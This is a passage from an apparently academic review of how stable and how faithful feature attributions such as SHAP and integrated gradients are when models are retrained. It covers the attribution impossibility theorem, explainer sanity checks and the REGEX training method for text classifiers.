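Chen and colleagues found the same spreading of credit in real data. They trained a linear model to predict mortality without body mass index, but observational SHAP still gave body mass index some importance because it is correlated with features the model did use. They also trained a model to predict loan defaults and ran a test similar to a deletion score, setting each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the features were ranked by interventional SHAP than by observational SHAP. They did not retrain their models with new seeds, but the calculation above implies that switching to interventional SHAP, the more faithful version, would make attributions differ more between models that rely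 on different correlated features.

Spreading credit is an error only if the aim is to explain a particular model. Chen and colleagues also took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. When they explained a sparse linear model, observational SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP did. A biologist looking for genes to test may therefore prefer observational SHAP, while a rejected loan applicant needs to know what the lender's model used.

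The effect also depends on how stability is measured. The halfway pull reduces the squared distance by three-quarters but leaves the features in opposite orders, so top-1 Jaccard is still 0 and the rank correlation is still −1. Rankings alone would show no change in stability from this kind of error.

### The attribution impossibility theorem

Caraker and colleagues turned the conflict between rankings into a theorem in 2026. Let φ_j(f) be the importance score of feature j in model f, for example its average absolute SHAP value. They define three properties of a ranking:

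- It is faithful to f if it puts j above k whenever φ_j(f) > φ_k(f).
- It is stable if it is the same for every model.
- It is complete if it puts one feature above the other in every pair.

The theorem assumes that at least two models score some pair of features in opposite orders. If they do, no ranking can be stable, complete and faithful to every model.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose φ_j(f) > φ_k(f) in model f and φ_k(f′) > φ_j(f′) in model f′, and suppose that some ranking is faithful, stable and complete. Because it is complete, it puts either j above k or k above j. If it puts j above k, stability requires the same order for f′, but faithfulness to f′ requires k above j. If it puts k above j, the same contradiction arises with f. Caraker and colleagues verified the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

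The proof applies however the models were trained, provided the assumption holds. Caraker and colleagues show that it must hold when two features are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their columns leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged. If a model gives the two features different scores, feeding it the columns in swapped order creates another model with the same expected loss and the two scores exchanged. If training also treats the columns alike and never produces tied scores, each ranking of the two features should occur in half of all runs, so two runs will disagree half the time. In a real dataset, one column usually fits slightly better by chance, so the split need not be exactly even.

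#### What "faithful" means in the theorem

Here, a ranking is faithful to a model if it matches the order of the model's attribution scores. The theorem takes those scores as given, so a ranking that matches the scores from SHAP or another explainer counts as faithful even if the explainer describes the model incorrectly.

The theorem does not limit how far deletion scores and average retraining stability can rise together. If a model gives two words importance scores of 0.31 and 0.30, a ranking that reverses them is unfaithful in the theorem's sense. But removing both words has the same effect in either order, and removing only the top-ranked word has nearly the same effect under either ranking. A single ranking could therefore be unfaithful in this sense to half the models and still get good deletion scores on all of them.

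The theorem also leaves out the size of the scores, which depends heavily on the type of model. Caraker and colleagues calculate that a lasso (a linear model trained to use few features) gives all the weight to one feature in a correlated group. A random forest, which averages many independently trained trees, gives interchangeable features almost equal scores when it has enough trees. Two large forests may still rank these features in opposite orders, but the difference would hardly matter to anyone who looked at the scores.

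#### Ways out

Well-separated features escape the theorem, because no two trained models put them in opposite orders. In practice the escape is a matter of degree. Let Δ be the average gap between two features' scores and σ the standard deviation of that gap across runs. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, a run puts the features in the less common order with probability

$$\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$$

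This probability is 16% when the gap equals one standard deviation and 2% when it equals two. Caraker and colleagues compared the formula with 1,325 correlated pairs from six datasets. It was accurate for gaps above half a standard deviation. For smaller gaps, it predicted reversals in 40% of runs, but they found reversals in 18%.

It is less clear how much two features' true effects must differ before reversals disappear. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, reversals disappeared once the true coefficients were 1.10 and 0.90. In another with the same correlation, a difference of 0.2 still left 48% reversals, which disappeared only at a difference of 1.0. Caraker and colleagues report both results without reconciling them, so neither threshold is reliable.

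The theorem also doesn't apply if training always produces the same feature ranking, because its assumption has to hold among the models that training can produce. Fixing the seed achieves this trivially when the data stay the same, but it gives no reason to prefer that ranking to the alternatives. When Caraker and colleagues fixed the seed and varied which 80% of the rows they trained on, 45 feature pairs were still unstable, compared with 67 when they kept the data and varied the seed.

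Finally, a ranking can give up completeness and report a tie, which is what averaging attributions over many models does for interchangeable features.

Changing the explainer may also help, but only if the new one ranks the features differently. Observational SHAP gives two identical features equal scores in every model, so the theorem's assumption fails for them. But if their correlation is even slightly below 1, observational SHAP gives the first feature a higher score in a model that uses only that feature, and the conflict returns. Caraker and colleagues prove more generally that observational SHAP does not avoid the problem when two correlated features have equal effects and interchangeable causal roles.

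### Models with the same labels and different gradients

The temperature models disagree only on inputs that never occur, such as a patient with a high Celsius reading and a low Fahrenheit one. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that two models can differ in their reasons, as measured by input gradients, even if they give the same label to *every possible* input.

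Their theorem concerns a classifier that assigns one of two labels according to the sign of a score h(x). For any function g of the input that is continuous, piecewise differentiable and bounded, there is a second score ĥ that gives every input the same label as h. The gradient of ĥ equals the gradient of g everywhere outside a strip along the decision boundary, and this strip can be made as narrow as one likes.

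The proof constructs ĥ from g. It adds a constant to g where h gives the positive label and subtracts one where h gives the negative label, with each constant large enough that the result has the same sign as the label. Constants don't change the gradient, so ĥ has the same gradient as g outside the strip. Within the strip, the proof scales the function down to reach zero at the boundary, so that the two sides meet.

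For example, let h(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so that only the first feature determines the label, and let g be the sine of the second feature. Outside a strip of width 0.2, the construction can give

$$\hat h(x_1,x_2)=\begin{cases}\sin x_2+2 & \text{if } x_1>0.1\\ \sin x_2-2 & \text{if } x_1<-0.1\end{cases}$$

The scores h and ĥ both give a positive label when x₁ is positive and a negative label when x₁ is negative. But at the point (1, 0), the gradient of h is (1, 0) and the gradient of ĥ is (0, 1). Both gradients are correct, since a tiny change in x₂ does change ĥ, though it doesn't change the label.

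The theorem does not extend to every explainer. Integrated gradients with the baseline (−1, 0) follows a path that crosses the decision boundary, where ĥ jumps from about −2 to 2. It gives (2, 0) for h and (4, 0) for ĥ, so x₁ gets all the credit in both models. Someone who wants to explain the label would get better agreement by switching from gradients to this explainer, without retraining.

Implementation invariance does not apply here because the two models have different scores. The training loss usually depends on the scores, so two models that predict the same labels can have different losses, and one may fall outside the Rashomon set.

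*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gives a related result for models that need to agree only on the data. For any classifier, it shows how to construct another that matches it there but whose explanations can be manipulated at will, and it demonstrates this for several explanation methods. The temperature models are a simple example of how this can happen. All the data lie on the line where the two readings are equal, so the data don't determine how a model behaves away from that line.

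These constructions show what is possible. To see what happens in ordinary training, Black and colleagues trained 500 networks with different seeds on each of several tabular datasets. They compared different models' input gradients for the same test input. As a baseline, they compared gradients for unrelated inputs within one model.

| Dataset | Top-five overlap, same input in different models | Top-five overlap, different inputs in one model | Rank correlation, same input in different models | Rank correlation, different inputs in one model |
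|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Epileptic seizures | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Warfarin dosing | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Taiwanese credit | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Census income | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.09 |

The overlap is the share of the top five features that two attributions have in common. On the seizure data, attributions for the same input in two models were about as different as attributions for two unrelated inputs. On the census data they were fairly similar, so gradients are not always arbitrary. Some of the disagreement on the German credit data may come from differing predictions, since for 57% of its test inputs, at least two of the 24 models in a comparison predicted different labels.

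### Predictions for better explainers and for different training

Improving the explainer can make explanations more stable across retraining only to the extent that explainer error caused them to disagree. If three-quarters of the squared distance between two runs' explanations comes from real differences between the models and the rest from independent explainer noise, even a perfect explainer can reduce that squared distance by only a quarter. Drawing more samples for SHAP should therefore improve stability at first and then stop helping, at a level that differs between datasets.

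Correcting a systematic error in an explainer could increase or decrease its stability. Stability should increase if the old explainer exaggerated the differences between models or responded to details that do not affect the prediction, as gradients do in the sine function example. It should decrease if the old explainer spread credit over correlated features or largely ignored the model. A comparison of explainers on the same trained models can therefore find that the more faithful one is less stable, even when faithfulness and stability are both measured correctly.

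Changing how a model is trained can go further, because it can reduce the difference between the models themselves. It will raise stability only if the new training procedure narrows the range of solutions that different seeds reach. With two identical features and a target equal to either one, a linear model fits perfectly whenever its weights add up to 1. A lasso penalty, which adds up the absolute weights, is the same for (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), so it doesn't favor any of them. A penalty on the squared weights is 1 for the first two and 0.5 for the even split, so every run should end up near the even split and have nearly the same faithful attribution. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect in the gene data, where a model that combined both penalties spread its weight over correlated genes, while the lasso selected a few.

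Srinivas's *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals* recommends training models to be smooth so that their gradients become less arbitrary. This should help when two models agree at the data points but one of them fluctuates between those points. Whether it helps with correlated features depends on what "smooth" means. Both temperature models and the even split are linear, so a penalty on curvature would not favour any of the three. A penalty on the size of the gradient would favour the even split, whose gradient has length 0.71, compared with 1 for the other two.

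Deletion scores can be misleading about whether training has narrowed the range of solutions. For the model with weights (1, 0), deleting the top feature reduces the output from 1 to 0, and keeping only that feature leaves it at 1, so comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both perfect. For the even split, either change leaves the output at 0.5. The more stable training procedure therefore gets worse deletion scores, although both attributions are correct. A training method that concentrates a model's reliance on a few features could raise deletion scores while lowering stability.

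Other training methods could raise both faithfulness and stability. Suppose training randomly replaces each of the two identical features with its average value, zero, half the time. A model that uses only one feature then has a mean squared error of 0.50 (with the target's variance set to 1). The best linear model gives each feature a weight of 2/3 and has an error of 0.33. This solution is unique, so different seeds should reach it. The model has also learned to handle inputs with missing features. Madsen and colleagues say their approach to language models also constrains the Rashomon set during training.

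If such a method works by making the models more alike, attributions from several explainers should agree better across seeds, and so should the models' predictions on inputs with features removed. If only the explainer the method was designed for becomes more stable, the models may still rely on different features.

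## Whether the more faithful explainers are also the more stable ones

Researchers can run several explainers on the same pair of retrained models, so that only the explainer varies. If more faithful explainers are also more stable under retraining, the explainer with the best deletion score should also give the most similar explanations between seeds. Zafar and colleagues measured both properties in 2021 but did not relate the two, although their published figures are detailed enough for a reader to relate them.

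### Four explainers on the same retrained classifiers

The study covers four kinds of text: financial headlines, single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and short biographies labelled with one of 28 professions. For each, Zafar and colleagues fine-tuned the encoders BERT and RoBERTa and a smaller, distilled version of each. For each of the 16 resulting cases, they used two seeds and computed attributions for 1,000 test texts. The table shows averages over the 16 cases, and overlap is the top-k Jaccard for the highest-ranked 25% of tokens.

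| Explainer | Tokens removed before the label changes | Overlap between two seeds | Overlap with the untrained model | Difference in overlap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients | 48% | 68% | 69% | −1.5 |
| SmoothGrad | 47% | 67% | 64% | 3.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 44% | 56% | 50% | 6.6 |
| SHAP | 27% | 65% | 29% | 35.6 |

Among the four explainers, the more faithful ones tend to be less stable, with a rank correlation of −0.8 between faithfulness and stability. Faithfulness is measured by the share of tokens removed, where a lower share is better and removing tokens in random order requires 62%. SHAP is the most faithful explainer in all 16 cases but has the highest overlap between seeds in only three, all with RoBERTa. Integrated gradients ranks second on faithfulness and last on stability, while plain gradients are the least faithful and the most stable.

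Subtracting the untrained-model baseline reverses this. The explainers rank in the same order by the differences in the last column as by faithfulness, so the rank correlation becomes +1. Dividing each difference by the gap between the baseline and the maximum score gives −0.05, 0.09, 0.13 and 0.50, which leaves the order unchanged.

SHAP has the largest difference in 15 of the 16 cases, and integrated gradients ranks above plain gradients in 15 as well. The full order of all four explainers holds in only six cases, mainly because SmoothGrad's rank varies. The data therefore support a large gap between SHAP and the gradient methods and a small one between integrated gradients and plain gradients, but give little evidence of where SmoothGrad ranks.

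### Explainers that barely respond to training

Input gradients agree well between seeds, but they agree about as well between a trained model and one with a random classification head. The two overlaps were within ten points of each other in 14 of the 16 cases for input gradients, 12 for SmoothGrad, seven for integrated gradients and none for SHAP. These counts hardly changed when Zafar and colleagues compared the top 10% of tokens instead.

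A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an encoder turns a two-word text into the vector 3x₁ + x₂, where the word vectors are x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1), and a head with weights u = (u₁, u₂) turns that vector into a score:

$$F = u\cdot(3x_1 + x_2) = 3u_1 + u_2$$

The gradient is 3u for the first word and u for the second, so it is three times as long for the first word, whatever the head has learned. SHAP, with deleted words replaced by zeros, gives the first word 3u₁ and the second u₂.

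If one seed produces the head (0, 1) and another produces (1, 0), the gradient ranking is the same for both models, and it would be the same for a random head. The SHAP ranking correctly reverses from one model to the other, because the first model uses only the second word and the second model uses only the first. Deleting the word that the gradient ranks highest does not change the first model's score. In this example, the less faithful explainer is stable because its ranking reflects the encoder that the models share.

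Similar behaviour had already appeared in image models. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced an image classifier's weights with random ones, block by block from the output towards the input. They used rank correlation to compare the attributions before and after on 200 images. Attributions from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, did not change at all. Those from input gradients and integrated gradients changed at first but then stayed much the same as more weights were replaced.

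Adebayo and colleagues suggested that these attributions mostly reflect low-level image features, which a network's architecture picks up even without training. Sundararajan and Taly challenged the finding the same year, and Adebayo and colleagues responded in an expanded paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*.

The same problem can make apparent gains in stability hard to interpret. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) scored whole sentences instead of tokens, using three datasets and four encoders. With SHAP, sentence scores overlapped more between seeds than token scores did in eight of the 12 dataset-encoder pairs, and overlapped less with the untrained model's scores in ten. With integrated gradients, sentence scores also overlapped more between seeds in most pairs, but they overlapped more with the untrained model's scores too, so some of the gain may have nothing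 to do with what the models learned.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) uses a different baseline to compare attributions from different language models. It shuffles one model's scores among text segments that share a property unrelated to their content. Any agreement that remains after the shuffling cannot come from the segments' content.

For a loan applicant whose lender retrains its model, the raw overlap measures how much of the explanation stays the same, and SHAP's 65% is no better than the 68% for plain gradients. SHAP does well after the subtraction almost entirely because its overlap with the untrained model is low. The corrected figures are therefore better evidence for faithful explainers responding more to training than for their agreeing more between seeds.

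### Doubts about the corrected ranking

With only four explainers, two orderings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24. Each case has only two initializations, so a single unusual training run could shift its result. The shared pretrained encoder may also raise the overlap between seeds for every explainer.

The faithfulness scores may be biased towards SHAP. Zafar and colleagues deleted a token by replacing it with the model's marker for unknown words. The two explainers that scored best also used this marker: SHAP as its own internal replacement for tokens, and integrated gradients as its baseline. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did not use it.

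The results also depend on how the gradient methods are set up. In the results above, each token's score is the length of its gradient. When Zafar and colleagues used the product of input and gradient instead, they had to remove 66% of the tokens on average with integrated gradients, which is worse than removing tokens in random order. They also tried four noise levels for SmoothGrad and kept the one with the best deletion score.

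Only the classification head of each untrained model is random, so the model keeps any encoder layers that fine-tuning changed in the first trained model. The second trained model has its own version of those layers. An explainer that mainly reflects the encoder can therefore give explanations for the first trained model that agree more with those for the untrained model than with those for the second trained model, which may be why input gradients have a negative difference.

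The accuracies of the untrained models confirm that they kept some knowledge of the task. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time on the two film datasets, but five of the eight untrained models were right only 20–30% of the time, and one was right 80%. A model that is wrong 80% of the time has separated positive from negative reviews but swapped the labels.

Swapping the labels could lower SHAP's baseline for a reason unrelated to faithfulness. SHAP scores have a sign, so a word that counted towards a positive label counts against it after the swap and drops in the ranking. The swap doesn't change the length of a gradient, which has no sign.

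The untrained distilled RoBERTa that classifies review sentences has 80% accuracy, so its labels are not swapped. In that case, SHAP's overlap was 62% between seeds and 33% with the untrained model, a difference of 29 percentage points. For the other three explainers, the difference was between −9 and 1. SHAP's lead therefore does not depend on swapped labels, though they may have exaggerated it.

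One untrained model, RoBERTa on full film reviews, seems to have predicted the same class for nearly every input. Almost no deletion changed its label, and its SHAP lists overlapped by 85% with those of the trained model. Without this case, the four differences become 0.5, 4.2, 9.7 and 40.3, in the same order.

SHAP's explainer noise raises a further doubt. In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues ran SHAP ten times on the same model and text. For BERT on full film reviews, scoring sentences instead of tokens raised the overlap between runs by a median of 62 points. Since overlap can't exceed 100%, the overlap between token-level runs must have been at most 38% on at least half of the reviews. Yet the earlier study reports an average overlap of 68% between two different BERT models on the same dataset.

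SHAP explanations of two different models should not agree more closely than repeated SHAP explanations of the same model. A likely explanation is that the earlier study used the same random samples for both models, so their sampling errors were similar and partly cancelled. If so, anyone who retrains a model and runs SHAP on long texts with new random samples should expect much less agreement than the 65% average suggests.

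### A case where the most faithful explainer was the most stable

Results for images look more favourable. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) trained five image classifiers on 50 categories from ImageNet, a large photo collection, leaving out a different fifth of the data each time. To measure faithfulness, they blanked out parts of an image and correlated the drop in the model's output with the attribution of the missing pixels. To measure stability, they compared two models' pixel rankings for the same image, using only images that both models classified correctly and one had not seen in training.

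RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes, was both the most faithful explainer (0.67) and the most stable (0.66). Input gradients scored 0.47 for faithfulness and 0.40 for stability. SmoothGrad was slightly more faithful than input gradients, at 0.48, but less stable, at 0.36.

Fel and colleagues also added noise to their models' weights. The stability scores of RISE and Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer, fell more than those of some other explainers. They observed that the more sensitive explainers also seemed to be more faithful. The results for the text classifiers fit this pattern, since SHAP was both the most faithful explainer and the one most affected by randomizing the head.

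The image results are inconclusive, however. The five models had different training data, so the stability scores reflect more than a change of seed. RISE and Grad-CAM also produce smooth maps in which neighbouring pixels get similar scores, and smoothness alone could make two maps agree better. An earlier study, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), likewise found that Grad-CAM gave the most similar maps for two different architectures and that SmoothGrad was among the least consistent. But every explainer it tested gave considerably different maps for two models with the same architecture.

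Some explainers gain stability for reasons that have little to do with the model. In the ImageNet experiment, multiplying the gradient by the input raised the explainer's stability score from 0.40 to 0.50. Fel and colleagues attribute such gains to the input, which is the same for every model and can dominate the product.

### Equally faithful attributions with different stability

An attribution can describe each model well even when the models differ. When Fel and colleagues randomized up to 30% of the layers or mislabelled up to 30% of the training images, faithfulness scores barely changed but stability fell. A faithful explainer should score well even on a bad model, as long as it describes that model correctly.

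The text classifiers show a similar pattern without any deliberate damage. Across all datasets and explainers, Zafar and colleagues had to remove on average between 40% and 42% of tokens for every encoder. The overlap between seeds ranged from 54% for RoBERTa to 74% for distilled BERT. The choice of encoder affected stability more than the choice of explainer did, and deletion scores did not reflect this difference.

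*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, November 2026) is the clearest example from tabular data. Balfaqih and Arief studied 5,964 international shipments of medicines and other health supplies, and trained six types of model to predict whether a shipment went by air rather than by land or sea. The models used 47 features, most of them yes-or-no indicators for the destination country. To test faithfulness, they replaced the five features that SHAP ranked highest with their average values.

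Replacing the values of five features chosen by SHAP changed the predicted probability by 18.3 percentage points on average, about four times the 4.7 points for five random features. For every type of model, the change was at least 14.0 points with SHAP's features and at most 7.2 points with random ones. SHAP's features also had the larger effect when Balfaqih and Arief filled in values drawn from the training data, which avoids impossible inputs such as a shipment that is 13% Nigerian. Replacing LIME's features changed the probability by 16.3 points, nearly as much as replacing SHAP's.

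Stability differed far more between the models. Balfaqih and Arief ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value in each of 20 training runs and compared every pair of runs. The Jaccard similarity of the top-five lists averaged 0.80 for gradient boosting, 0.76 for a random forest and 0.38 for a small neural network. On average, two runs of gradient boosting shared about 4.4 of their top five features, and two runs of the neural network shared about 2.8. Two random lists would share about 0.5.

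Comparing whole rankings reverses the order of the models. A linear model is then the most stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.92, while the tree-based models fall to between 0.76 and 0.79. They fall because most of the 47 features have little effect on the tree-based models' predictions, so the order of those features at the bottom of the ranking is mostly noise. The most stable type of model therefore depends on whether the user cares about the top five features or all 47.

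Each run changed the split into training and test data as well as the training seed, so the models learned from different shipments and SHAP explained a different set of 100. A changing split inflated the instability in Caraker and colleagues' tumour data, so the freight figures probably understate retraining stability. All six models used the same split in each run, so the comparison between models is fairer than the absolute figures. But the smallest network's accuracy also varied much more than the other models' did, so some of its disagreement may have come from runs that trained badly.

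The deletion test doesn't establish Balfaqih and Arief's conclusion that the disagreement between types of model reflects real differences rather than artifacts of the explainer. When most features barely matter, even an explainer with sizeable errors could beat random deletion. The study also doesn't show whether the more faithful attributions were the more stable ones, because it measures stability only for SHAP and reports the range of deletion results across models without giving each model's result.

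### Other studies that report both properties

Three more studies from 2026 report a faithfulness test and some test of stability, but none gives a correlation between the two. Watson and colleagues published a weak correlation in 2021. If anything, it suggests that less faithful explanations were slightly *more* consistent, but it mixes different models and explainers.

The most informative of the 2026 studies, *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026), concerns neural networks that plan delivery routes. Afifi trained six variants of such a network, with four seeds each. To measure faithfulness, Afifi altered the customer with the highest attribution and checked whether the network chose a different next stop. Input gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT scored within two percentage points of each other on this test. They were also about equally stable, with the top customer matching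 in roughly half of the comparisons between seeds. Because the three methods were so close on both measures, we can't tell from this comparison whether more faithful explainers are also more stable.

Correlations across the six variants compare different models, not different explainers. The share of changed decisions has a correlation of 0.47 with one measure of stability, agreement between seeds on the top customer. Its correlation is −0.76 with another measure, agreement on which *type* of constraint matters most, such as vehicle capacity or delivery times. With only six variants, a correlation at least as strong as −0.76 would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The 0.47 is even weaker evidence, because agreement on the top customer varied only from 50% to 52%.

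One pattern in Afifi's results does match the results for the text classifiers. The variants with a standard attention encoder agreed on the main type of constraint in 95–99% of comparisons, more than any other variants. But their attributions depended least on training. Altering the top customer changed the decision only 1.7 times as often in a trained network as in one with random weights, compared with 3.5 to 4.2 times for the other encoders. Afifi infers that these variants' attributions partly reflect the architecture.

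*Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, by Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), found that explanations can be both highly faithful and highly stable for models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. They used boosted trees with 13 features and a version of SHAP that computes exact values for trees. Feature rankings from different seeds and groups of students had correlations of 0.99 or more. To test faithfulness, they removed features and retrained the model, so that it didn't have to handle unfamiliar inputs. On the larger dataset, removing the top five features lowered the AUC, a measure of accuracy on which guessing scores 0.5, from 0.777 to 0.647, while removing five random features lowered it only to 0.750.

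The near-perfect stability is less impressive given how Padi and colleagues trained the model. Every tree used all the rows and columns, so a new seed added no randomness to the training itself and changed only which students were used for training and testing. With hundreds of thousands of interactions or more and large gaps between the leading features, the ranking was unlikely to change. Two other ways of ranking features did about as well as SHAP on the faithfulness test, but the study does not measure their stability.

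It does measure stability for two versions of SHAP. One follows the training data's path through the trees, which takes some account of correlated features. The other, interventional SHAP, is more faithful to the model. On the larger dataset, interventional SHAP was slightly less stable, with a correlation between seeds of 0.990, compared with 1.000 for the other version, when the runs were matched. On the smaller dataset, the two were almost equally stable. A gap in this direction is expected if spreading credit over correlated features hides differences between models. But interventional SHAP also drew a random sample of background rows in each run, and that noise could explain such a small gap.

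The third study, *MCIR* (2026), presents an explainer designed for correlated features and compares it with SHAP and other methods. The study measures stability by how closely feature rankings from different subsamples of the data agree, and scores faithfulness separately by deletion. If only exact feature matches count, an explainer can look unstable just because it picks different features from the same correlated group, so *MCIR* also measures agreement between groups. On that measure, SHAP was the most stable explainer at every grouping threshold tested. Neither stability measure isolates the effect of the training seed.

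When features can easily replace one another, a ranking that is faithful to one trained model may be a poor guide to which features are useful to another. *Illusion of Explainability* (2026) examines models that identify crops from satellite images, in which different bands of the light spectrum carry overlapping information. Rankings of the bands passed the usual perturbation tests, but models retrained on only the five highest-ranked bands did slightly worse than models retrained on only the five lowest-ranked. The differences were not much larger than the variation between seeds, and they reversed direction when the bands were ranked by the magnitude of the same scores.

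## Training models for faithful explanations and then retraining them

Changing how models are trained can remove real differences between retrained models, which a better explainer cannot do. Li and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether such a change raises faithfulness scores and retraining stability together, using REGEX, a training method for text classifiers that they presented at a workshop in July 2023. They trained classifiers with and without REGEX and compared their faithfulness scores, then trained both kinds again from different initializations and measured how well the attributions agreed.

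### The four training losses

Li and colleagues fine-tune the pretrained encoder BERT on a weighted sum of four losses. Ordinary fine-tuning, their baseline, uses only the classification loss.

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{classify}}+0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{gradient}}+0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}}+0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}$$

The gradient loss is the length of the classification loss's gradient with respect to the word vectors, plus a term for the size of the model's weights. It favours models whose loss barely changes when the input changes slightly. For the adversarial loss, the training procedure finds the tiny change to the word vectors that most alters the model's output, and penalizes the difference in output. This method, called virtual adversarial training, needs no labels because it compares the output with the model's own prediction for the unchanged text.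 Li and colleagues call these two losses "robustness improvement", meaning that they make predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input.

The attention loss is the only one that uses explanations. At each step, the procedure computes integrated gradients for the correct label, masks the 15% of tokens with the lowest scores, and runs the model on the masked text x̃ as well as the full text x. It then compares the model's attention on both versions with the integrated gradients of the full text:

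$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attention}}=D\bigl(\text{att}(x)\,\|\,\text{IG}(x)\bigr)+D\bigl(\text{att}(\tilde x)\,\|\,\text{IG}(x)\bigr)$$

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. Suppose a three-word text has integrated gradients of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the model's attention is (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The divergence is

$$0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.7}+0.3\ln\tfrac{0.3}{0.2}+0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.68$$

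If attention moves to (0.6, 0.25, 0.15), the divergence falls to 0.02. The model therefore learns to attend most to the words that matter most according to its own integrated gradients.

REGEX takes 2.1 times as long as ordinary training and hardly affects accuracy. On the six datasets, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) changed by −0.8 to +1.8 points. The classifiers also became harder to fool. When Li and colleagues attacked 400 film reviews with small edits, such as substituting named entities, the attack overturned 45 of the ordinary model's correct predictions but only 12 of the REGEX model's.

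### Faithfulness scores on six datasets

The six datasets are single sentences from film reviews (SST), full film reviews (IMDB), Yelp reviews, and Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments. Li and colleagues scored a random ranking and five explainers: attention, scaled attention, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, and the product of input and gradient.

Their normalized scores measure each change in the prediction against the change caused by removing the whole text. If p is the probability of the predicted label, and neither keeping nor deleting tokens raises it,

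$$\text{sufficiency}=\frac{p_{\text{kept}}-p_{\text{empty}}}{p_{\text{full}}-p_{\text{empty}}},\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=\frac{p_{\text{full}}-p_{\text{deleted}}}{p_{\text{full}}-p_{\text{empty}}}$$

Here p_kept is the probability when only the top-ranked tokens remain, and p_deleted is the probability without them. If the probability is 0.90 for the full text, 0.50 for an empty text and 0.80 for the top tokens alone, sufficiency is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Higher is better on both scores. The table lists scores for ordinary training first, then for REGEX, with each model tested on the kind of text it was trained on.

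| Dataset | Sufficiency, random | Sufficiency, scaled attention | Sufficiency, integrated gradients | Comprehensiveness, random | Comprehensiveness, scaled attention | Comprehensiveness, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38 → 0.30 | 0.51 → 0.68 | 0.41 → 0.49 | 0.19 → 0.22 | 0.39 → 0.56 | 0.26 → 0.43 |
| IMDB | 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.55 → 0.82 | 0.36 → 0.53 | 0.16 → 0.17 | 0.48 → 0.71 | 0.24 → 0.32 |
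| Yelp | 0.23 → 0.35 | 0.32 → 0.82 | 0.25 → 0.53 | 0.12 → 0.10 | 0.20 → 0.64 | 0.16 → 0.23 |
| Digital music | 0.34 → 0.50 | 0.56 → 0.73 | 0.39 → 0.62 | 0.13 → 0.18 | 0.32 → 0.60 | 0.17 → 0.24 |
| Pantry goods | 0.25 → 0.55 | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.27 → 0.52 | 0.20 → 0.15 | 0.42 → 0.50 | 0.25 → 0.17 |
| Instruments | 0.16 → 0.52 | 0.34 → 0.82 | 0.17 → 0.58 | 0.26 → 0.16 | 0.52 → 0.58 | 0.29 → 0.19 |

Sufficiency rose in all 30 combinations of dataset and explainer. Comprehensiveness rose in 23 and fell in the other seven, all on the Amazon datasets. Some scores also fell when Li and colleagues tested models on a different kind of review. For a model trained on SST and tested on Yelp, the sufficiency of scaled attention fell from 0.56 to 0.51. For one trained on pantry reviews and tested on instruments, the comprehensiveness of attention fell from 0.40 to 0.13. The abstract's claim that REGEX improves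 the scores "in all settings" is therefore too strong, and Li and colleagues acknowledge some of the exceptions in the paper.

Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with explanations, because sufficiency also rose for the random ranking. On the Amazon datasets, it rose by 0.27 on average for the random ranking and by 0.34 for the five explainers. A random ranking can't become more faithful, so about four-fifths of the sufficiency gain on these datasets may come from models that can make the same prediction from almost any few words. On the other three datasets, the random ranking gained only 0.02 on average and the explainers gained 0.25.

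If a model can predict without many of its input words, deleting words should change its output less. That would lower comprehensiveness for every ranking of the words, including a random one, and explain why most of the drops in comprehensiveness occurred on pantry goods and instruments.

Subtracting the random score corrects for much of this. After this correction, the explainers' lead over the random ranking grew in 27 of the 30 combinations for sufficiency and in 24 for comprehensiveness. Scaled attention's lead grew on all six datasets by both measures, although in sufficiency on digital music it rose only from 0.22 to 0.23. Integrated gradients' lead on pantry goods shrank by both measures. REGEX raised the faithfulness scores of most explainers, but by less than it appears from the raw sufficiency scores.

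Li and colleagues also ran a test that does not require the original model to process incomplete text. They trained a new classifier on only the tokens an explainer had selected, between 2% and 20% of each text. When DeepLIFT selected the tokens by explaining a REGEX model, the new classifier's F1 score was 0.4 to 3.5 points higher on all six datasets. With scaled attention, the score was higher on five of the six. This is good evidence that these explainers found more informative words for REGEX models, but the original model may not have relied on the words that help a new classifier.

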